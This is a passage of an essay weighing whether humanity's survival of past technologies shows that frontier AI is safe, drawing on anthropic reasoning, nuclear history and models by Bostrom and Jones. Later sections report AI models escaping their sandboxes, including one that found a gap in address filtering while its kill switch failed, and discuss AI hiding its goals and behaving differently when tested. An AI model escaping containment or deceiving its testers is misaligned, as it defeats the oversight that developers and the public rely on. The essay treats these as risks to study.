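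They explain it with a supervolcano like Toba in Indonesia, which erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have come close to wiping out humanity. Let P be the chance of such an eruption in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, someone who knows only that humanity survived should put the chance that an eruption happened at

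PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the chance of an eruption (P) is 50%, the chance that humanity survives one (Q) is 10%, and humanity is certain to survive if there is no eruption. The chance that survivors find an eruption in their past is then 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. The real chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that if an event would certainly kill everyone, we should have no confidence in estimates of its probability based on history.

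Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a well-known argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. In 1983 Hut and Rees reasoned that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon with far more energy for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that no one could have observed the destruction of their own planet, and they prefer the method in Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, so such disasters must be rare, with a chance of less than one in a billion per year.

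*Anthropic Shadow* deals mainly with natural hazards, but people have extended the argument to technology. They argue that survivors would look back on fifty successes whether each gamble carried a 1% or a 5% risk, so the eight-to-one ratio is no evidence that the risk was the lower one.

### Why survival still counts

The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

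Thomas (2024) defends this way of thinking in detail in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where the Earth's volcanoes can't hurt her. Both know the whole history of the Earth. Jill would have lived to see humanity die out, so she can plainly treat its survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. The only difference in Jack's information is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas cannot see how that bears on volcanoes, so he concludes that Jack should agree with Jill.

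The arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 is correct, but it covers only half of the evidence. Suppose the record shows one eruption in eleven periods, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending humanity. We can compare two possible rates, one eruption every two periods and one every eleven.

- Humanity is 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods at the lower rate.
- Among histories that humanity survives, exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate, because survivors tend to come from histories in which few eruptions happened.

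Together, the two effects favour the lower rate by 281 / 3.9, or about 72 to 1. Counting eruptions with no correction for survival gives the same ratio. Thomas thinks people who believe in the anthropic shadow see the second effect but overlook the first. Toby Crisford raised a similar objection in an earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*.

Selection can still mislead people who look for survivors. Thomas describes a man who recruits ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This shows almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had already reached 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be impressive.

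A defender of the shadow could answer that humanity resembles the hand-picked centenarians if the universe contains many inhabited planets, since someone would survive somewhere at almost any level of risk. That reply depends on contested rules for reasoning about one's own place in the universe. Thomas also needs a contested premise, that people can keep trusting ordinary probabilities even when an event affects how many people will ever live. But everybody already uses his premise to judge coins and dice, and his argument is stronger. The eight-to-one ratio holds as long as the fifty technologies are comparable to the next one.

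### Disasters that leave witnesses

The dispute hardly applies to smaller disasters, because if a technology killed a tenth of humanity, the other nine-tenths would still be there to record it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), a post about what the history of nuclear weapons shows. No human-made disaster has yet killed 10% of the world's population. The Second World War, perhaps the closest, killed 2–3%.

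This is useful evidence about dangers that vary in scale, such as wars and epidemics. If a type of weapon could kill everyone, people would probably see it kill millions first. Shah accepts that the argument would be considerably weaker if most risks were all-or-nothing.

A comment on *Nuclear war anthropics* points out that a nuclear war could have destroyed most of the United States and the Soviet Union while people elsewhere survived. Since many people would have been alive to observe it, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence about how likely such a war was. But the first nuclear test seemed to carry a risk of leaving no survivors.

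### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the response. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory that built the bomb, discussed the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton, and they decided it needed further experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. But when the Trinity test went ahead in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

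Bethe had good reasons for his confidence. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, he compared the material around an exploding bomb with the centre of an ordinary star. The star is much hotter, so nuclear reactions around the bomb would be even less frequent than the slow ones in stars. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he later recalled that Enrico Fermi had jokingly offered bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, to relieve the tension.

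A secret report by Teller and two colleagues gave the full argument in 1946, a year after the test. Hot air loses energy as radiation, and the fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the air loses it. Wherever the physicists were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse, and the losses still exceeded the gains. In the abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, they acknowledged one "disquieting feature", which was that the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6. They added that only bombs far larger than those then planned could produce such heat.

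Scientists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s and measured the missing quantities. Fusion turned out to be even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, the experimenters did not learn directly why anyone wanted the numbers.

The physicists of 1945 could not appeal to a track record, because nobody had exploded an atomic bomb before. They relied on a theory of how the danger would work. That was a much better basis for a decision than a list of earlier inventions that had not burned the sky. It still left the possibility of a mistake in the theory. If there was a 1% chance that the argument contained a serious error, and a 1% chance of disaster if it did, the risk was

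0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,

however small a figure the argument itself produced. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 230,000 lives. These percentages are invented, but the chance of error was not zero, as a later test showed.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers believed only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 also produced tritium, a fuel for fusion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, including islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Historians dispute how many died.

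American scientists had by then carried out more than forty nuclear tests, but Castle Bravo was their first test of a hydrogen bomb with dry lithium fuel. The designers' good record was with other bombs, so they could not learn from it about the danger of lithium-7.

### How to count a near miss

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but several incidents could have led to it.

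- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one from exploding.
- During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it.
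- In November 1979 the computers of the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet attack, because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Nielsen credits Arkhipov and Petrov with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. That may be too strong, because witnesses disagree about what happened on Arkhipov's submarine, and Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But both incidents were dangerous, even if neither man's decision alone prevented a nuclear exchange.

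Experts on existential risk draw opposite lessons from the near misses. Shlegeris thinks they show that people can't safely handle extremely dangerous technology. The other camp, as he presents it, distrusts dramatic stories and prefers questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons anyone would use in war over the next fifty years. The answer was none, and Shlegeris admits he would have lost that bet, because he would have given that outcome perhaps a 30% chance. But he says he would have won many others, such as one on whether a country would build a "doomsday machine" to retaliate automatically.

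To put his point about the bets in numbers, suppose an optimist in 1945 had put the chance of no nuclear attacks at 90%. That result favours the optimist over Shlegeris by three to one. But if a government then adopted a reckless policy that the optimist had thought 5% likely and Shlegeris 30%, that would favour Shlegeris by six to one. The optimist could fairly answer that only the first bet was about the disaster itself. The two results are compatible, since governments have been reckless with nuclear weapons but their recklessness has not yet caused a nuclear war.

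Shah suspects that some unknown "filter" prevents the worst failures. It could plausibly be, for example, that officers doubt their instruments because they know how much harm a mistake would do. The other explanation is luck, and 81 years are too few to tell the two apart. If the chance of nuclear war was 1% a year, the world had a 44% chance of getting through those years without one. If it was 0.1%, the chance was 92%, so the record is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. But over the next thousand years, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding nuclear war at the lower risk, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance at the higher.

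A nuclear war might not kill everyone, but a reply to the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that we should consider more than the death toll. By devastating the nuclear powers, a war could also end international cooperation and release biological weapons, leaving the survivors less able to prevent the next catastrophe.

Shlegeris wrote that people in his camp tended to put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 40–80%, while the other camp said 1–10%. The nuclear record can't explain a gap this wide, so most of the gap must come from what each camp already believed about people or about AI.

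### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, because people don't check how harmful a technology will be before inventing it and can't uninvent it afterwards.

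Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. Physicists had no way of knowing this before they understood fission. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Probably no city would have been safe for long. Nielsen adds that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said he knew a way to build a nuclear weapon that was too simple to describe in public. The shortage of bomb material is what stops people from using such a method.

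Inferring from past draws how many black balls remain in the urn requires assuming that the balls are well mixed. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, ten of them black. If they are well mixed, fifty draws have about a 60% chance of missing every black ball. If the black balls all lie at the bottom, the first fifty draws will always miss them, and we can't use the clean record to judge what lies further down.

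Invention looks more like the badly mixed urn. Nielsen argues that deeper understanding of nature brings greater power to help and to harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they could do that too, though at great expense. Nielsen thinks that biotechnology is now making world-changing destruction possible for much smaller groups. If that is right, a list of inventions that starts with the plough mostly covers technologies that could not have killed everyone.

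The urn also makes a technology's colour seem permanent. Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, because the answer depends on institutions as well as inventions. Fire was a constant danger to wooden towns. Arsonists can still use matches, but builders changed their materials and cities set up fire brigades, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. This example also supports optimists where defences have time to develop, but a technology that is both cheap and very destructive might not allow that time.

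### How many alarms were false?

Optimists often cite needless scares, and critics of regulation have published long lists of them. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a check of such claims. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which somebody had alleged that governments over-reacted, and compared each with the latest scientific reviews. They accepted only four as genuine false alarms:

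- the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against swine flu
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on the irradiation of food
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize.

About a third of the 88 cases were real dangers. One was acid rain. Government scientists found damage in high-altitude spruce and fir forests, though critics had dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests. The evidence on another third was still uncertain. In most of the rest, the government had never acted, or acting against one risk had increased another.

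We can't infer from four false alarms in 88 cases how often warnings in general prove false, because the cases came from a few critics' lists and not from a random sample. Hansen and Tickner also counted a warning as a false alarm only if there had been official regulation and there was high confidence that the danger did not exist. That definition is reasonable for a study of over-regulation, but it excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because governments never restricted the vaccine. A count of how often people fear harmless technologies should include that claim. Some of the cases the review classed as uncertain may also prove to be false alarms. Mobile phones were in that group, and in 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found no link between the phones and brain cancer.

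False alarms can do harm as well. About 45 million Americans received a vaccine for a swine flu epidemic that never came, and a few hundred people developed a paralysing nerve disorder. *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, rejects the assumption that over-regulation does little harm. The deaths from coal smoke after Germany closed its nuclear reactors support that objection.

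Still, the 88 cases weaken the simple version of the track-record argument. Many of the fears said to have "come to nothing" were correct, and others came to nothing because people acted on them. For example, the ozone layer is recovering partly because governments banned CFCs, so a forecaster who counts the recovery as a success for technology can't use it as an argument against bans.

### Choosing the comparison

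The number fifty in the survival calculation was arbitrary. One person might count electricity as a single technology, and another might count the motor, the telegraph and the electric chair separately. The table shows that this choice greatly affects the result.

| Technologies survived | Chance if each carries a 1% risk | Chance if each carries a 5% risk | Evidence for the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
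| 3 | 97.0% | 85.7% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 7.7% | 8 to 1 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 0.004% | 3,800 to 1 |

A list of 200 technologies that humanity has survived would consist mostly of inventions, such as the zip and the sewing machine, that could never have caused extinction. Surviving those is no evidence that we would survive a technology that could, so including them makes the optimist's case look much stronger than it is.

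A stricter list would include only technologies that could plausibly kill a large share of humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Few others come to mind, so the list is closer to three than to fifty, and three successes are almost no evidence either way. Optimists can fairly object that critics are defining the list so narrowly that no record could reassure them. The best protection against this is to choose technologies by how they could do harm, before looking at how each case turned out.

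A short list can still be useful if people study how each danger was handled, and not only how it ended. Ben Pace, another commenter on Shlegeris's post, suggested doing this for everything that might have become a major disaster. A safe result after careful tests is better evidence than the same result after a series of blunders. By that standard, the nuclear stand-off is not encouraging. The atmospheric calculation before Trinity is, though it would have been more so if the scientists had already had the measurements.

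### Technologies that people turned down

Any list of past gambles leaves out the ones nobody took. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, names human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies humanity chose not to develop or stopped developing. He cites them as precedents for refusing to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything.

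Some of these refusals have held better than others. Dozens of countries prohibit reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court sent him to prison. Eugenics is a poor example of restraint, since American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws before abandoning the practice. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

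If societies tend to refuse the technologies that seem most dangerous, the ones they accept will have a better record than possible inventions as a whole would, much as inoculators' results looked better because they turned away frail patients. That record would then be a poor guide to a technology that earlier caution would have ruled out.

The missing cases could also support the optimist. Editing embryos might one day have spared many families a fatal inherited disease, and no list of technology's victims would include those families. Nobody knows how the refused gambles would have ended. There was also little money to be made in most of them, so they are weak evidence that governments could restrain a technology from which companies expect enormous profits.

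## Is frontier AI the same kind of gamble?

Past technologies can guide a decision about AI only if AI can go wrong in roughly the ways they did. When inoculation killed a patient or a reactor exploded, most of society was unharmed and had time to respond. Whether AI failures would be as limited and leave as much time to respond depends largely on how fast companies develop AI and how quickly everyone else comes to rely on it.

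### The case for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have time to adapt. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but developers still have to turn those methods into products, and the products won't make much difference until organizations change how they work. This process took about forty years with electricity, because factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

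Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Researchers compared the tool's warnings with what happened to patients and found that it had missed about two-thirds of the cases. Self-driving cars are another example. California suspended the permit of one company, Cruise, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise later gave up its taxi service.

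Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of losing control in the same way. They argue that a capable system can do great harm only if people give it power, such as control of money, machinery or weapons. They doubt that organizations would put AI in charge of anything important before it had worked reliably on lesser tasks, where its faults would show. They recommend audits, monitoring and reliable ways to shut systems down, but oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power and leave society more exposed if one of them failed.

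If this view is right, AI belongs with industrialization and electricity. It could still do great damage, as industrialization did in the mill towns, but governments would have years to notice and respond.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) narrows the disagreement. They wrote it with people who had written *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Both sides agreed that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon, and that a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous. The normal-technology view is therefore partly a forecast about the pace of AI development and deployment.

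### Research that skips the slow step

The obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere are much weaker inside an AI company. Staff can use a new model as soon as it works, without waiting for regulators to approve it or for hospitals to retrain their staff. If the model speeds up their research, the next one arrives sooner and may speed up the research further.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence on whether this is happening. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, and Anthropic is one of the leading developers. Over eleven weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal results for released and unreleased models and its figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

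The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real work. Narayanan and Kapoor could also fairly reply that faster research does not mean faster adoption, since a hospital will take as long as before to trust the result.

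Still, every figure in that range is above one, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Faster research leaves less time to correct mistakes. Governments took thirteen years to go from the first scientific warning about CFCs to a treaty. If AI research proceeds at twice its old pace, developers will make as much progress in six and a half years as they used to make in thirteen.

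Some harms also do not depend on adoption. A model can break out of a test environment before anyone has sold it to a customer. The normal-technology account is therefore much better at explaining how AI will affect hospitals and offices than at showing that developing stronger models is safe.

### What do the developers know?

The leaders of AI companies have said that their own product might cause human extinction. Mill owners did not think this of steam engines, and the engineers who built reactors expected accidents to affect a region at worst. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a wider category than extinction.

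Some such warnings may be partly advertising, as sceptics suspect, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research behind modern AI, signed the same statement, and neither was selling a model.

The warnings don't supply a probability that anyone can check. Before the Trinity test, physicists could at least calculate whether the fire would lose heat faster than fusion supplied it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a future AI system will behave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies write a structured argument, with evidence, that a training run is safe before they continue it. The company calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration and admits they are harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour emerges at each level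 of capability.

Testing has limits too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities which matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Even specialists have misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15–30% this year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

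The public knows less than the companies do. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable commercial motive and possibly a good safety motive, since publishing the methods might speed up the race. But the removal means voters have to take the main conclusion largely on trust.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of the difference this makes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, the company acknowledged that the factor might already exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The numerical difference is trivial, but an outsider who saw only the public version would not have known how close the company was to a factor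 of two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The evidence does not point to imminent disaster, but the people best placed to judge were unsure whether the models had crossed that threshold.

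### Who decides?

A few companies make most of the important choices about frontier AI, under some regulation and heavy commercial pressure. Austrians voted on whether to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, but no electorate has voted on whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything.

The companies say they should not decide alone. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. The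 proposal built on earlier calls, including one in July from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies.

Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. About two months later, METR published its finding that Anthropic was speeding up.

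A cautious company would also do this if it feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, though doing so may look like hypocrisy. Gardiner's bleak argument about climate change does not fully apply here, because AI developers, unlike distant generations, can negotiate, inspect one another and retaliate against cheats.

Having so few decision-makers is bad for consent, but it makes restraint easier. Parliament could not have persuaded thousands of mill owners to stop buying machines, whereas a small number of chemical companies could agree to give up CFCs. Frontier AI is like CFC production in this respect, at least while training the strongest models requires enormous computing power. But restraint is harder with AI because nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence, as DuPont had for CFCs.

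### Two pauses at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its most advanced training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and that the company was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical.

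A second escape followed within weeks. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that the model had found a gap in the internet address filtering and that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

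OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes the company made afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually search for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

This is encouraging in much the same way as the response to the Cutter accident. The harm was small, people noticed it quickly, and OpenAI stopped despite a strong commercial reason to continue. Constantin quotes the company's claim that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has stopped development twice, which is evidence against the view that AI development cannot be stopped.

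The pauses are weaker evidence that companies would stop for long. The September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI chose when to end it. It also followed a second containment failure, which happened even though the company had strengthened its safeguards in response to the first. If a kill switch fails during a limited escape, there is little reason to expect it to work against a more capable system.

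The greatest danger might also give no such warning. In a footnote to *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might hide both its goals and its abilities. This would require awareness of its own situation, and he cites growing evidence that present systems are beginning to show it. Radiation and carbon dioxide behave the same whether or not anyone is measuring them. If an AI system could behave differently when tested, a long series of tests that found no problem would be less reassuring than the same series for a reactor.

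How much of the damage people could undo depends on what went wrong, and nobody could undo an existential catastrophe. A company can withdraw a faulty product or delete a model that only it has. If thieves have copied the model, or the company has released it for anyone to download, the company cannot recall it, although defenders may be able to limit the harm.

Past technologies are therefore a fairly good comparison for AI products in ordinary use, where customers can see many of the failures and refuse to buy. They are a much weaker comparison for the training of ever stronger models, because a small group can move quickly in private and the worst failure would leave no chance to try again.

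### Bostrom's risky surgery

Refusing a technology can be a gamble too, as Germany's reactor closures showed, and refusing AI might be a far larger one. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

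Suppose that people alive today can expect another 40 years on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now, compared with never launching it, raises expected lifespan if

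(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − (40 / 1,400) ≈ 97%.

The limit is far higher than Bernoulli's 10.6% for inoculation because the gain is a life 35 times as long, rather than about three extra years. Bernoulli could also estimate the real risk from lists of the dead, whereas for AI, x is a matter of judgement, and experts' estimates range from almost zero to almost one.

The result depends heavily on how much success would be worth. If success made life k times as valuable as it is now, the highest worthwhile risk would be 1 − 1/k. Bostrom also considers a more modest case, where superintelligence raises life expectancy from 40 years to only 60. Then k is 1.5 and the limit drops to 33%.

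People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Bostrom allows for this with a standard formula from health economics. In the simple calculation above, the formula makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, which lowers the highest acceptable risk only to 93%. Someone who thought the long life three times as good would accept a risk of up to 67%.

Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Then a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each would leave expected lifespan roughly unchanged. Almost everyone would reject such a plan, so expected lifespan must leave out something important, whatever one thinks of AI.

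Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and sets aside more exotic considerations. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so he isn't presenting 97% as an acceptable risk.

### How long would it pay to wait?

The choice between launching now and never launching is also unrealistic, because people could wait until the technology was safer. A patient might likewise postpone an operation until surgeons improved, at the risk of dying in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that the danger starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting raises expected lifespan until the danger has dropped to

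(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after success, 1/1,400. The speed of safety progress, r, is about 0.105 if the danger falls by 10% a year. The table applies his formula to several cases.

| Yearly fall in danger | Launch once danger reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
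| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high.

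The death rate he uses is too high, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At a rate of 1/40, 2.5% of the living, or about 200 million people, would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.76%, because most people are not yet old. With the real rate and a danger that falls by 10% a year, it would be best to wait longer, until the danger was down to between 6% and 10%, depending on how much the population had aged by then, instead of 19%. His general point holds, since people still die during a delay.

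The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the danger falls by 10% a year, then by Bostrom's formula someone who can expect to live another 9 years should stop waiting when the danger reaches 51%, while someone who can expect another 60 should wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

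In a more detailed model, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before a system exists and the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan in this model, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

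That plan works only if somebody stops at the harbour. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading company uses up some of its lead over its rivals, but he puts that lead at only a few months. OpenAI's September pause was of this kind and lasted eleven days. A longer one would probably need an agreement between companies or governments. Bostrom fears such an agreement might drive the work to less careful developers, move it into the military, or turn into a permanent ban.

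Better medicine without superintelligence would also change the answer. Bostrom says that if doctors were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait fifty years for safer AI, because most people could expect to still be alive. More limited AI might help to produce such treatments, so the patient in his comparison may have a third option, which is to take a drug that keeps him alive while the surgeons practise.

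### Häggström's objection

Häggström admires much of Bostrom's earlier work, including his warnings about AI, but finds the new paper reckless. Apart from its focus on people alive today, his main complaint is that it measures how long and how well people would live but largely ignores what they want. He expects that if ordinary people were asked whether they would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would dismiss the question as crazy.

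That is a guess, not a survey result, though it seems a fair one. If someone understood the offer and refused even a 1% risk, by the formula above they would value the long life at less than 1.01 times their present one. More likely, they are not trying to maximize their expected years. They may care about their grandchildren or about the world carrying on, or object to a company taking the risk on their behalf. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young also care about the old.

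Häggström also points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient signs a consent form before heart surgery, and with AI the surgeon would be operating on eight billion people at once. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, but not everyone, because requiring that would amount to a ban. He dismisses Bostrom's disclaimer about policy as a way of avoiding responsibility, because powerful readers may take the conclusions literally.

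Bostrom can reasonably answer that philosophers should be free to work out the consequences of a view they do not fully hold. Requiring consent also has a drawback, since a majority vote to wait would bind a dying minority who might have chosen the operation. But some people will be overruled either way, and a vote is a much better way to decide who than a race between companies.

### Jones on growth and extinction

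In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to get richer. He imagines that AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society can run it for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the gains.

One more year of AI adds 10% to what people consume and costs them a 1% chance of losing everything. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, it is worth continuing as long as

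0.01 × v < 0.10, which means v < 10.

In the United States today v is about 6, so the bet is worth taking at first. As people grow richer, v rises, because another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. The right time to stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value.

| What each doubling of income adds to wellbeing | Years of AI use | Final income, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
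|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

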